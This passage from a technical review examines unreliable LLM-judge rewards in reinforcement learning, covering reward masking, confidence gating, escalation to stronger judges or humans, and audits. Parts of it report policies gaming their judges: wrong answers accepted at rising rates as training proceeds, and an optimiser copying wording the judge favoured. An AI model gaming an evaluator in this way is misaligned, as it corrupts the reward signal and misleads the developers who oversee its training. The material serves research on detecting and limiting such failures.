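A mask that removes unreliable rewards should have a fairly smooth effect as its threshold changes. Liu and colleagues tried several thresholds with Gemini and DeepSeek, testing each policy on 1,000 HealthBench prompts:

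| Threshold | Answers masked | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0% | 0.314 | 0.295 to 0.335 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 | 0.254 to 0.294 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 | 0.312 to 0.351 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 | 0.281 to 0.323 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 | 0.233 to 0.271 |

Masking 2% of answers lowered the score by four points, while masking 5% raised it by almost two. Differences between training runs are a more likely explanation than the masking itself, since it is hard to see why removing the most disputed 2% would do harm if removing a few more helps. The intervals don't account for these differences because they reflect only the choice of test prompts. DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini showed a similar pattern, with scores of 0.331 unmasked, 0.337 at a threshold of 0.35, 0.365 at 0.30 and 0.235 at 0.25.

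The GPQA results are steadier, perhaps because each is an average over five training runs. All four thresholds gave validation scores 0.7 to 3.1 points above the unmasked score of 0.349. But the relationship between threshold and score was still uneven, and the validation set was only half of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions.

One appendix isolates the mask's effect better by using GPT-4o-mini alone to supply the reward and DeepSeek only to identify disputed answers. The score was 0.342 with the mask and 0.339 without it. When both judges supplied whole-number ratings, the masked average scored only 0.295, lower than either judge alone. Weighting alone didn't help, so the full gain seems to require both the mask and the weighted ratings.

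Another concern is that GPT-4o-mini helped train the best policy and also graded it. When Liu and colleagues regraded the answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, RaRE still ranked first, with 35.5% against 33.2% for DeepSeek alone. But the masked average of Gemini and DeepSeek fell to 32.2%, below DeepSeek's score, which leaves one configuration with a clear lead on HealthBench.

Liu and colleagues don't report a run that masked the same number of answers at random, so we can't tell whether the mask helped because of which answers it covered or for some other reason, such as a change in the size of the updates.

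Even if the mask works, masking based on self-disagreement might not. In four further runs with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the mask removed about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.61% of those. The judges disagreed because GPT-4o-mini was consistently more lenient, so asking it again would probably have produced the same generous rating. Such differences are common. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that citation judges with similar accuracy scores differed substantially in how often they accepted bad citations and rejected good ones.

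### Removing circular preferences

A single judge can contradict itself even if it compares each pair of answers only once, because its preferences can form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A). *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes these cycles before computing the reward. The paper's method was first called Deconflicted Graph Rewards and later Topological Consensus Rewards.

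The judge compares every pair of answers in the group. The method then uses a fast approximation to search for the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts, and discards the verdicts that contradict the ranking it finds. Each answer's reward is its wins minus its losses in the remaining verdicts.

Suppose the true order of five answers is A, B, C, D, E, and the judge gets every pair right except that it prefers E to B:

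| Answer | Wins minus losses, all verdicts | After discarding "E beats B" |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +4 |
| B | 0 | +1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −2 | −2 |
| E | −2 | −3 |

The wrong verdict, that E beats B, had made B tie with C and D tie with E. It creates two circles, because B beats C and C beats E, and B also beats D and D beats E. The further apart two answers are in the true order, the more circles a wrong verdict between them tends to create, so counting circles can help a gate act on serious contradictions and ignore close calls. But a single circle of three answers doesn't show which verdict is wrong, and a judge that always prefers longer answers produces no circles, so this method can't detect that bias.

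Circles are fairly rare. In groups of four, they appeared in 5.0% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A low rate doesn't mean a judge is accurate. Among four prompts for Qwen3 32B, the one with the fewest circles (2.3%) also had the lowest accuracy (76.8%), because it led the judge to declare more ties.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO, five times for each method, and included the control that RaRE lacks:

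| How the reward treats circles | Arena-Hard score (standard deviation over runs) |
|---|---|
| Ignores them and uses the win rate | 51.6 (1.0) |
| Removes verdicts at random | 51.6 (0.9) |
| Reverses suspect verdicts | 51.0 (1.0) |
| Fits scores to all verdicts (HodgeRank) | 52.5 (1.0) |
| Discards verdicts that contradict the best ranking | 52.9 (1.1) |

Removing verdicts at random had no effect, so it does seem to matter which verdicts are removed. The gain of 1.3 points is about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. It is more believable because, in a separate comparison, the method beat the win rate under all four judge prompts, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The lead over HodgeRank is much less certain. HodgeRank keeps every verdict and finds the scores that best fit them all, so using all the verdicts together may matter more than withholding some of them.

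### Weighting updates by the judge's confidence

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, use downweighting in a system called COSE. One model writes questions, checks whether they are valid, answers them and judges the answers. It trains with PPO, the older method from which GRPO developed. The weight of each update to the model's question answering is:

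question's quality × confidence in the question check × confidence in the judgment

COSE sets a minimum weight of 0.1. In one example, the model correctly calculates a train's speed, and the update gets a weight of 0.78 × 0.91 × 0.94 = 0.67. In another, the model calculates that a leaking tank will fill in 20 minutes, but the right answer is 30. The judge gives this answer a score of 0.55 with a confidence of 0.31, and the weight comes to 0.51 × 0.62 × 0.31 = 0.098, which COSE raises to 0.1. The wrong answer still earns some reward, but its update gets about a seventh of the correct answer's weight.

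Removing the weights reportedly lowered the average mathematics score from 79.6% to 69.3% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 81.4% to 68.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. However, some of the scores are hard to believe. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, reportedly rose from 44% to 95% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 30% to 83% on GPQA after training only on its own questions.

The confidence formula also makes the large effect of the weights difficult to explain. For each token, confidence is 1 minus the entropy of the model's prediction divided by the largest possible entropy, and COSE averages this over the judge's whole output. Qwen3 chooses among about 150,000 tokens, which makes the largest possible entropy so high that a judge split evenly between "correct" and "incorrect" would still have a confidence of 0.94 at that token. For its average to fall to 0.31, the judge would have to be as uncertain at a typical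 token as if it were choosing among thousands of equally likely ones. In ordinary use, the formula should give nearly every judgment a high confidence. Removing the weights also removes the question's quality score, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's doubt.

### Filtering preference data

Developers can also apply a gate before training, when a judge labels pairs of answers. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) does this to train a judge of images and text. It starts with pairs in which one answer is presumed better, for example because the researchers deliberately made the other worse. The current judge compares each pair in both orders, and only pairs it gets right both times enter the next round of training. This filter is stricter than a consistency check because it also rejects pairs on which the judge is consistently wrong. But it needs a preferred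 answer known in advance, which a judge supplying reward for new answers doesn't have.

*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) filters answer pairs by sampling eight verdicts from a judge on each pair and keeping the pair if at least five agree. This is a weak test, because a judge that flipped a coin between two verdicts would pass it 73% of the time. The researchers randomised the order of the answers when they built the pairs, and in the filtered data the two positions won almost equally often (43.7% and 46.2%). This suggests little position bias on average, though position could still have decided individual pairs.

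Filtering out pairs where the judge's verdict changes when the answer order is swapped would also leave training data with fewer fine distinctions, because Brocai and Becker's judges contradicted themselves mostly on close pairs. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, keeps those pairs as weak preferences.

### When gating leaves tied rewards

Under GRPO, a policy learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal, and a gate makes such groups more common. Suppose answers are sampled in groups of eight and a judge passes 90% of them. Without a gate, all eight answers get the same verdict in 43% of groups. If the gate withholds 30% of verdicts at random, the remaining verdicts are all the same in 56% of groups. If it withholds half of the fails and none of the passes, the figure is 66%.

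A gate may remove the training signal from the groups where a single verdict matters most. If seven answers pass and one fails, the failed answer has an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. Withholding the single fail reduces all eight advantages to zero, which prevents a large mistake if the verdict was wrong but loses everything the policy could have learned from the group if it was right. The developer could recover that signal by sending the case to a stronger judge.

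Finer scores can produce a better policy even when they are less accurate. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compares judges that mark each rubric criterion true or false with judges that rate it from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight training setups. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, they were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four setups, yet they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. A gate that raises accuracy could therefore make training worse if it creates too many ties.

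Heavy masking causes a different problem when the unmasked ratings still differ. Suppose a gate masks six answers in a group of eight, and the other two have ratings of 3.0 and 3.1. The six get the mean of 3.05, which makes the group's standard deviation tiny. Dividing by it gives the two unmasked answers advantages of −2 and +2, so a trivial difference in rating produces a strong update. Leaving out the division avoids this. Liu and colleagues' settings for RaRE list standardisation within each group but also list reward scaling as switched off, so it is unclear whether their runs were affected.

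Dividing by the group's spread can also cancel downweighting. If a gate moves every reward in a group halfway towards the mean, the spread halves too, and the advantages don't change. To reduce the influence of a doubtful group, the developer has to apply the weight after calculating the advantages. Withholding reward may also teach a policy to give disputed answers, because they earn a neutral reward instead of a low one.

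## When should a disputed verdict go to a stronger judge or a person?

Escalating a verdict is worthwhile when the second judge is much more likely than the first to be right about that case. The first judge's disagreement with itself doesn't show this, because some cases are hard for every judge. Stronger judges also repeat many of weaker judges' confident errors, so people need to check some verdicts that no judge has disputed.

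### The price of a second opinion

Let *e*₁ be the probability that the first verdict on a case is wrong, and *e*₂ the probability that the second opinion is wrong. If a wrong reward does harm *L* and the second opinion costs *c*, escalation pays when

(*e*₁ − *e*₂) × *L* > *c*

With a fixed budget, the best cases to escalate are those where the gap between *e*₁ and *e*₂ is largest, which may not be those where the first judge is least certain. Suppose a developer can afford 100 calls to a stronger judge:

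| Where the calls go | First judge wrong | Stronger judge wrong | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that turn on a fact only the stronger judge knows | 40% | 10% | 30 |
| Pairs of nearly equal answers | 50% | 45% | 5 |
| Verdicts the first judge gives consistently | 6% | 3% | 3 |

The first judge contradicts itself most on nearly equal pairs, but escalating them achieves little. Errors on those pairs also tend to do less harm, so *L* is smaller.

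### A chain of judges

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a procedure for making this choice when evaluating chatbots and summaries. The developer first sets how often accepted verdicts must agree with people, for example 85% of the time. A cheap judge then compares each pair of answers. If its confidence clears a threshold, its verdict stands. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If the last judge in the chain is also unsure, the pair gets no verdict.

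The confidence score comes from "simulated annotators". The judge sees the pair of answers in five prompts, each containing five examples of earlier choices by a human annotator, and predicts what that annotator would choose. The researchers average the judge's probabilities over the five prompts. If the judge gives answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, its confidence in A is 0.7.

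On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, this raised GPT-4-turbo's AUROC to 0.72, from 0.64 for the probability from a single prompt. It also cut the calibration error, the average gap between the judge's confidence and its real rate of agreement with people, from 0.22 to 0.10. When the researchers filled the examples with random choices instead, AUROC was still 0.71 and the calibration error 0.11. Most of the gain on this benchmark therefore came from varying the prompt and averaging, so the method is close to a rewording check. On a set of summaries, random choices kept most of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the gain in AUROC.

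The chain ran from Mistral 7B through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4-turbo, and the researchers set its thresholds with 500 human-labelled pairs. They repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data and designed the procedure to miss its target in at most 10% of them.

| Data | Target agreement | Coverage | Accepted verdicts that came from GPT-4 | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 56% | 44% | 90.8% |
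| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63% | 18% | 91.0% |

On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 without a gate agreed with people on only 78% of pairs. The full chain, with five prompts per judge, cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one prompt per judge, it cost 0.66 times as much and still covered 61% of pairs.

People would not easily settle the pairs that the chain does not accept. Jung and colleagues had three to five people compare each of 600 pairs. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs that the chain had accepted, and 82% did on pairs that it had not. One person's answer to a pair that the chain had not accepted would therefore differ from the majority view nearly a fifth of the time.

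### What 59 checks can establish

The guarantee relies on an exact bound that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose a person checks 59 randomly chosen accepted verdicts and finds no errors. If 5% of accepted verdicts were wrong, the probability of drawing 59 correct ones would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Any higher error rate would make that result less likely. The developer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. With 58 checks, the probability would be 5.1%, just too high for that conclusion.

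When some of the checked verdicts are wrong, the bound is the error rate *R* at which the developer would see so few errors with probability δ, here 5%. For *w* errors in *m* checks, *R* solves

Σ (from *i* = 0 to *w*) C(*m*, *i*) × *R*ⁱ × (1 − *R*)^(*m* − *i*) = δ

It takes 93 checks to support a claim that the error rate is below 5% if one verdict is wrong, and 124 if two are. Five errors in 100 checks give a measured error rate of 5%, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 10%.

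Ignoring this margin makes a guarantee unreliable. When Jung and colleagues chose the loosest threshold at which GPT-4's measured error rate was below the limit, that threshold kept errors within the limit in only about half of the splits. Their own procedure starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it only while the upper bound on the error rate stays within the limit.

### Searching the web before giving up

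Instead of a stronger judge, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, gave the same judge more information. Their judges decided whether a model's answers to factual questions were right:

1. The judge replies "True" or "False" from memory. The closer the two probabilities are to each other, the greater its uncertainty.
2. If the uncertainty is below a first threshold, the verdict stands.
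3. If not, the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. The new verdict stands if its uncertainty is below a second threshold.
4. If the judge is still unsure, it abstains, and the system marks the case for a person.

In one example, a model answered that Steve Carell voices Jack Kahuna Laguna in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The judge agreed from memory and called this a well-documented fact. It rejected the answer after reading search results that named Johnny Depp.

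The researchers used 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. They set the two thresholds on half of the questions, choosing the pair that accepted the most verdicts while keeping the Clopper-Pearson bound within the limit, and tested them on the other half. These are the averages over 100 random splits for Qwen3 8B with a limit of 20% errors:

| Questions | Coverage from memory alone | Coverage with web search | Errors among accepted verdicts |
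|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 16% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 12% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 18% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 18% |

A 20% limit on wrong verdicts is lenient for a training reward. At a 10% limit, coverage with web search was 63% on TriviaQA and 87% on PopQA, but only 2% on Natural Questions and 4% on HotpotQA. At a 5% limit, it was 12% on TriviaQA and zero on the other three datasets.

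Asking the judge whether its first verdict was right, without giving it new evidence, raised coverage on HotpotQA only from 5% to 7%. With the web-search prompt but no search results in it, coverage still reached 57% on HotpotQA and 83% on TriviaQA. Much of the gain from web search therefore came from the different prompt, perhaps because a judge that sees no supporting evidence rejects doubtful answers more readily.

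The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because the Clopper-Pearson bound holds only for thresholds chosen in advance, and Badshah and colleagues searched through many pairs of thresholds on the same data they used to compute the bound. When they corrected for this search, coverage at the 20% error limit fell from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions. They consider the correction far too cautious, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases, and average error rates stayed within the limit without it.

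More evidence cannot help a judge that misuses the evidence it already has. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied claims with mixed evidence, where the correct label is "conflicting". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a caveat about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. A panel of three judges rejected the claim outright, with an average confidence of 0.96. Four newer judges wrongly picked a side on 21% to 48% of 150 such claims. A confidence gate would accept many of these verdicts, and further search would not help because the judges already had the evidence they needed. Asking a different question might help. When asked separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong.

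### Why training breaks the guarantee

All these bounds assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Moderate changes may do little harm. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others, at least 90% of splits still met the target, although coverage at the 85% target fell from 63% to 55%. But those chatbots had not been trained against the judge. Badshah and colleagues say that calibration must be redone when the model that writes the answers changes, and in reinforcement learning that model changes with every update.

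Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how quickly a threshold can go out of date. Small Qwen2.5 policies trained with GRPO on school mathematics problems, and the reward came from a judge without an answer key. Before training, Wang fitted the judge's scores to the true correctness of the policies' answers, then set a threshold that accepted 80% of correct answers. Neither the judge nor the threshold changed after that. For the policy with 0.5 billion parameters, the share of wrong answers above the threshold rose sharply:

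| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101 to 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% |

Suppose the policy gives 100 answers and half are correct. At first, the 3B judge would accept 40 of the 50 correct answers and 13 of the 50 wrong ones, so 25% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Later it would accept 43 of the 50 wrong ones. Even if it also accepted every correct answer by then, 46% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

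With the 3B judge, the share of wrong answers accepted reached about 49% after only 17 steps, or roughly 1,100 answers. A developer who labelled 200 fresh answers every 17 steps to reset the threshold would be labelling nearly a fifth of the policy's output. Larger batches would reduce the labelled share, but small calibration sets can also lower coverage. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated on 200 questions instead of 1,000, coverage on HotpotQA at the 20% limit fell from 74% to 55%.

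*PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean a fixed judge agreeing less with people as its cases change. Drift can happen without any training, and optimising against the judge makes it worse. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automated optimiser raised its score from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying wording the judge favoured.

Calibration doesn't always fail during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports on a judge designed to give accurate probabilities. Over 25,600 answers that Qwen3 1.7B produced during training, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, about half that of an ordinary judge built on the same model, and its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Wang's judges deteriorated within 9,600 answers, so the choice of judge matters. But the researchers could confirm that calibration held only because they had an answer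 key for every sample.

### What escalation adds during training

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested escalation during a training run. A fast reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B compared each pair of answers and sent uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower reasoning model.

The router uses a measure of uncertainty meant to avoid calling the stronger judge on close pairs. It distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which exists because people would disagree about a pair, from epistemic uncertainty, which exists because the reward model has seen too few similar examples. A stronger judge can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, so the router ignores how evenly the reward model splits its preference and measures how far the pair lies from the model's training data. A judge's disagreement with itself reflects both kinds of uncertainty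 without separating them.

On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with known preferences, the first calls helped most:

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy | Gain per 100 extra calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.3% | |
| 58 | 88.0% | 1.2 points |
| 274 | 89.2% | 0.6 points |
| 719 | 90.6% | 0.3 points |
| 1,270 | 91.6% | 0.2 points |
| 2,985 (all) | 92.3% | 0.04 points |

Sending 1,270 pairs at random gave only 89.1%. On the harder RM-Bench, where the reward model was right 68% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 88%, each 100 calls kept adding 0.25 to 0.29 points until the router had sent 44% of the pairs. DeepSeek-R1 also took longer on uncertain pairs. The RewardBench test ran for 540 seconds with 719 uncertain pairs, compared with 361 seconds with 719 random pairs.

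Xu and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 20,000 prompts, with four answers to each:

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard, uncertain pairs sent | Arena-Hard, random pairs sent | AlpacaEval, uncertain pairs sent | AlpacaEval, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 28.1 | 25.40 | 25.40 |
| About 7,600 | 28.9 | 26.5 | 26.28 | 25.70 |
| About 10,700 | 28.9 | 27.7 | 26.34 | 25.14 |
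| About 21,000 | 29.8 | 28.5 | 26.45 | 25.98 |

The first 7,668 calls to the stronger judge on uncertain pairs added 0.8 points on Arena-Hard, or 0.1 points per 1,000 calls. All 21,363 calls added 1.7 points, or 0.08 per 1,000. Escalating uncertain pairs beat escalating random ones in all six comparisons. But escalating 7,523 random pairs lowered the Arena-Hard score by 1.6 points, which suggests that differences between training runs are about as large as the gains. Another possible cause of the drop is that the researchers turned DeepSeek-R1's wins and losses into near-certain preferences, which gave escalated pairs more influence on the policy than the others.

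*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) used a gate based on the judge's own confidence. Jev is a commercial judge that returns only a probability, here the probability that a response is harmful. When its confidence in either verdict was below 0.93, the response went to GPT-4o-mini. At the end of training, 2% and 10% of harmful requests succeeded in two Llama 3.1 8B runs with this gate, compared with 4% and 15% in two runs without it, a difference within the margin of error. The policies trained with the gate were also less useful, refusing 50% and 39% of harmless requests that merely sound risky, compared with 26% and 16% without it.

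The second judge's errors explain much of this. In a human-labelled sample, GPT-4o-mini caught seven of the nine harmful responses that Jev was unsure about, but it also called 58% of the harmless ones harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol would have reduced that rate to 26%. The second judge therefore needs to be tested on the kind of cases it will receive, since its overall accuracy may not predict how well it judges them.

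### Does a second judge add evidence?

A second judge adds less evidence if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared the errors of ten judges, made up of five open models with two prompt styles each, on 1,133 pairs with trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

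effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

For ten judges, this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5. The number describes how precisely the panel's votes measure an average. It doesn't mean that three or four independent judges would make equally good decisions.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between frontier judges from different providers (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier judge and an open model was only 0.07.

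These figures give a rough estimate of what a second opinion would reveal. Suppose a frontier judge gives 1,000 verdicts and 80 are wrong:

| Second judge | Wrong verdicts it disputes | Correct verdicts it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Another frontier judge (92% accurate, correlation 0.56) | 32 of 80 | 32 of 920 |
| An open model (66% accurate, correlation 0.07) | 44 of 80 | 304 of 920 |

The second frontier judge would repeat 60% of the first one's errors. The open model would catch more of them, but it would also dispute a third of the correct verdicts, so replacing the first judge's verdict with the open model's would make the reward much worse. The open model's disagreement is useful only as a warning, as in RaRE's mask, or as a reason to ask a person.

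The first judge's confident errors may be even harder for another judge to catch. In Lee, Moon and colleagues' human-labelled sample, Jev confidently passed ten responses whose final human label was "harmful". GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. These were borderline cases, though, because at most one of the two human annotators called each response harmful.

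### Checking verdicts that no judge disputes

If people review only disputed verdicts, they won't find the errors that the first judge makes consistently and a second judge also misses. Random checks give every accepted verdict the same chance of review, whether or not it was disputed.

Settling a disputed case improves one reward, but such checks can also reveal that the judge always passes a certain kind of bad answer. The developer can then fix the judge before it rewards thousands more. A developer with 200 human checks at each stage of training could use 60 on random accepted verdicts and the rest on disputed ones. If 5% of the accepted verdicts were wrong, 59 random checks would be enough to find at least one error with 95% probability. Measuring the error rate precisely takes many more checks (Chang and Zhang's figure is 738).

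Rare errors take many random checks to find. If a fault affects 1% of accepted verdicts, it takes 299 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. A second judge can make the search more efficient by separating the accepted verdicts it disputes from those it supports. Lee, Moon and colleagues did this when they had people label 200 responses. People judged 13.3% of the responses harmful where Jev had confidently passed them but another safety model had objected, compared with an estimated 0.1% where both models had called them safe.

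The developer should still check some of the verdicts that both judges support, because there are so many of them that even a low error rate can produce a large share of the errors. Suppose the second judge disputes 2% of accepted verdicts, and the error rates match that sample, at 13.3% for disputed verdicts and 0.1% for the rest. The overall error rate is then 0.02 × 13.3% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or 0.36%, and more than a quarter of the errors are in the undisputed group. Human labels also correct the second judge's false alarms. Without those labels, Lee, Moon and colleagues would have overestimated the share of harmful responses among Jev's confident passes by a factor of seven to nine.

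An audit's results, like a threshold, apply only to the policy that produced the answers. Lee, Moon and colleagues sampled answers from the last 50 steps of training, so their audit measures the error rate at the end but not whether it was rising. Detecting a rise requires new random samples from several points in the run, judged by people using the same standard each time.

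## What does a model learn from a judge's consistent mistakes?

A gate lets the judge's consistent mistakes through. The policy mostly learns a mistake about a single answer only for that question, but several mistakes on a recognisable kind of question can change how it treats all questions of that kind. Rewarding the policy for agreeing with itself avoids the judge's mistakes but reinforces the policy's own.

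### Which mistakes reach new questions

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs that used GRPO to train two policies, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the chance of acceptance was above one half. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing.

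One of their graders rewarded a fixed, arbitrary 35% of all possible wrong answers, so its mistakes were perfectly consistent but followed no pattern. After the policies had trained against it, this grader accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers to training questions, but only 35% to 36% of their wrong answers to new questions, about what chance would produce. The policies had memorised the wrong answers that the grader rewarded and learned nothing that carried over to new questions.

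Other mistakes carried over much further. This table divides each mistake's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions:

| The grader's mistake | Share of the effect that carries over |
|---|---|
| Accepts arbitrary wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Rejects correct answers to a random half of the questions of every kind | 0.04 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Rejects correct answers because its threshold is strict | 0.17 to 0.27 |
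| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects most correct answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

What matters is whether the policy can recognise the pattern from the question or from the shape of its own answer.

### Twelve verdicts on former capitals

The main judge, Qwen3.5 9B, gave a probability that each answer was correct. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 80% of the untrained Llama's answers, including about half of the wrong ones, and the trained policy almost never abstained. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold to 0.98, so that the judge accepted only about 35% of answers. Since 83% of Llama's answers were right, a judge that accepts so few must reject more than half of the correct ones. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of only 0.96.

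Seventeen of the training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve of them correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. The researchers then asked about 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama gave the right capital for 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it answered "I don't know" to 98% of the former-state questions it had previously answered correctly, but to only 1% of the present-day ones. Training had not erased the answers, because when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused.

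Strictness explains part of the loss. Policies that abstained equally often after training on an answer key with random rejections refused 54% of the former capitals. To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, the researchers copied another strict judge's rejections and changed only how many of the twelve correct answers the grader rejected:

| Correct answers rejected, out of twelve | Known former capitals Llama refuses | Known former capitals Qwen refuses |
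|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

They repeated the test with Llama, using more lenient rejections from the Qwen judge at a threshold where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Accepting all twelve answers led to an average refusal rate of 5%, and rejecting all twelve led to 90%. Each condition had only three runs, but the refusal rates did not overlap between conditions.

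The policies also exaggerated the judges' tendencies. A strict OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained with this judge refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states.

### Why accuracy and abstention rates did not show the loss

In the lenient test, the policy that refused 90% of questions about former capitals abstained on 6% of ordinary test questions, while the policy that refused 5% abstained on 8%. A developer watching the abstention rate would have seen nothing wrong. The average reward, recomputed with the answer key on a scale of 0 to 100, was 71.4 for the first policy and 74.1 for the second. A developer could not have told from that gap that the problem was with capitals.

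Training with strict judges mostly shifted policies' refusals from one kind of question to another. Per 100 new questions, these policies declined to give an answer they knew 25.5 times, compared with 26.6 times for policies that had trained with random rejections and abstained equally often.

A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss, because the judges rejected many of the same answers. At the strict setting, the panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the Qwen policy refused 85% of the former-capital questions and the Llama policy 95%. The panel separated right from wrong answers better than its individual members did, so it could have used a looser threshold. At one such setting it would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but the researchers did not train a policy at that setting.

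Counting the judge's rejections by kind of question before training would have helped reveal its consistent mistakes. A developer can count rejections among the answers that at least 31 of the untrained policy's 32 samples agree on, which were right 92% of the time for Llama, and look for kinds of question where the judge rejects most of them. Rejection counts from the training questions revealed a second weak spot, questions of the form "In what country is X?" Policies trained with the strict judges refused 83% of new questions of this kind that Llama had reliably answered correctly, compared with 42% after training with random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. At the more lenient threshold, though, the counts barely predicted which kinds of question the policy would refuse.

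### What carries over to a gate

Below the threshold, an answer earned zero, which is less than "I don't know" earned. A gate that withholds reward instead gives the disputed answer an advantage of zero. Suppose the policy answers a question about the capital of Yugoslavia eight times, with six answers of "Belgrade", one of "Zagreb" and one "I don't know". The advantages depend on what happens to "Belgrade":

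| Treatment of "Belgrade" | "Belgrade" | "Zagreb" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts it | +0.54 | −2.33 | −0.90 |
| Judge rejects it | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Gate withholds the verdict | 0.00 | −2.00 | +2.00 |

Withholding removes the push against "Belgrade", but "I don't know" still becomes more likely relative to it because "I don't know" earns a fixed reward higher than that of the wrong answer, "Zagreb". This effect would fade as "Zagreb" became rare, since a group with only "Belgrade" and "I don't know" would have equal rewards. Withholding should therefore cause a milder loss than rejection, but Yue and Vance did not train any policies that way. Discarding the whole group would avoid the problem.

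In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, a checker gave zero to correct answers that used a common mathematical format. The policy dropped the format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. But *Checking the Checkers* reports that the policy stops improving when false rejections cover a whole domain. If abstaining earns nothing, a gate that withholds nearly every verdict on one kind of question would also leave the policy little to learn from on those questions.

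The result on capitals applies most directly to gates that treat disagreement as failure. If a judge outputs "yes" for "Rome" 96% of the time, a rule that requires "yes" on all of five runs rejects the answer 18% of the time, and a rule that requires it on all of twenty rejects the answer 56% of the time. Adding runs to such a rule has much the same effect as raising the confidence threshold.

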